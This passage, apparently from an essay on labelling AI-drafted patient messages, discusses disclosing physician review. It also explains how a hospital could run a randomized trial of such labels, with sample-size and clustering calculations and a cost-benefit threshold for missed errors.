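The last option is to review the output without mentioning the review. If a hurried doctor catches only a quarter of the errors, patients still benefit from those corrections and have no new reason to read the message less carefully. But the hospital loses a chance to persuade patients who would otherwise ignore good advice. It would still have to disclose the AI wherever the law requires that, and such a quick check may not meet the EU's standard for substantive review. Leaving out the label can also mislead patients if the message carries the doctor's name and they assume the doctor wrote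 it.

### Testing a label before use

A hospital can test what a label does by randomly assigning people to see the same answers with no label, a bare label or a precise one. The answers have to include correct and incorrect ones, and the hospital should record how often people accept each kind. It should also ask what people would do, such as which day they would wash their hair, not just how much they trust the answer.

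The wrong answers should be real errors that the reviewers missed. A specialist with more time could find them by auditing the reviewed answers. Invented errors may be easier to spot than those that survive a review. Using real ones also keeps the label true, because a doctor did review the answers. The participants should be volunteers who know that the advice isn't meant for them, so that nobody acts on a wrong answer.

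The test needs more people than most of the experiments on labels have had. Suppose that readers catch 40% of errors without a label and the hospital wants to know whether a label reduces this to 30%. With p₁ and p₂ as the two catch rates, the number of observations needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The formula gives 7.84 × 0.45 / 0.01, or 353 observations per group, and more exact versions give about 355. Each observation is one person's response to one wrong answer, so correct answers don't count towards the total. Detecting a fall from 40% to 35% would take about 1,470 per group.

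The 355 observations also have to be independent. The simplest way to ensure this is to show each person only one wrong answer. If each person sees five, their responses will probably resemble one another, because some people are more careful than others. With m wrong answers per person and a correlation of r between one person's responses, the hospital has to multiply the total by

1 + (m − 1)r.

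If r is 0.1, showing each person five wrong answers raises the total number of wrong answers needed per group from 355 to 497. That requires only about 100 people per group, but they will see far more errors than usual and may become suspicious. The hospital should also use many different errors, because a label might make people miss a wrong dose without affecting how often they notice a wrong phone number.

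If the test finds no significant difference, the label could still be harmful. With 355 observations per group, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way, so an observed fall of 2 points could reflect a real fall of 9. The hospital should decide in advance how large a fall it would accept, then check that the largest fall within the margin of error does not exceed that limit.

To test whether the details of a label matter, the hospital could put the same answers through a quick review and a thorough one, and keep only the answers that neither review changed. Some people would then see a label describing the quick review and its error rate, and others would see a label describing the thorough review and its error rate. Both labels would be true. If both groups relied on the answers equally, the details would not be helping people decide how much to rely on an answer.

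Finally, the hospital has to weigh the extra errors people miss because of the label against the extra good advice they follow. Suppose the label lowers the share of wrong answers people catch from 40% to 30% and raises the share of correct answers they accept from 70% to 80%. If 3% of reviewed answers are wrong, then for every 1,000 answers, people act on 97 more correct ones and 3 more wrong ones. The label does more good than harm unless acting on a wrong answer is more than about 32 times as bad as ignoring a correct one. If 15% are wrong, people act on 85 more correct answers and 15 more wrong ones, and the threshold falls to less than 6 times. A wrong drug dose would exceed that threshold, so the hospital would need to improve its review of doses before advertising it.
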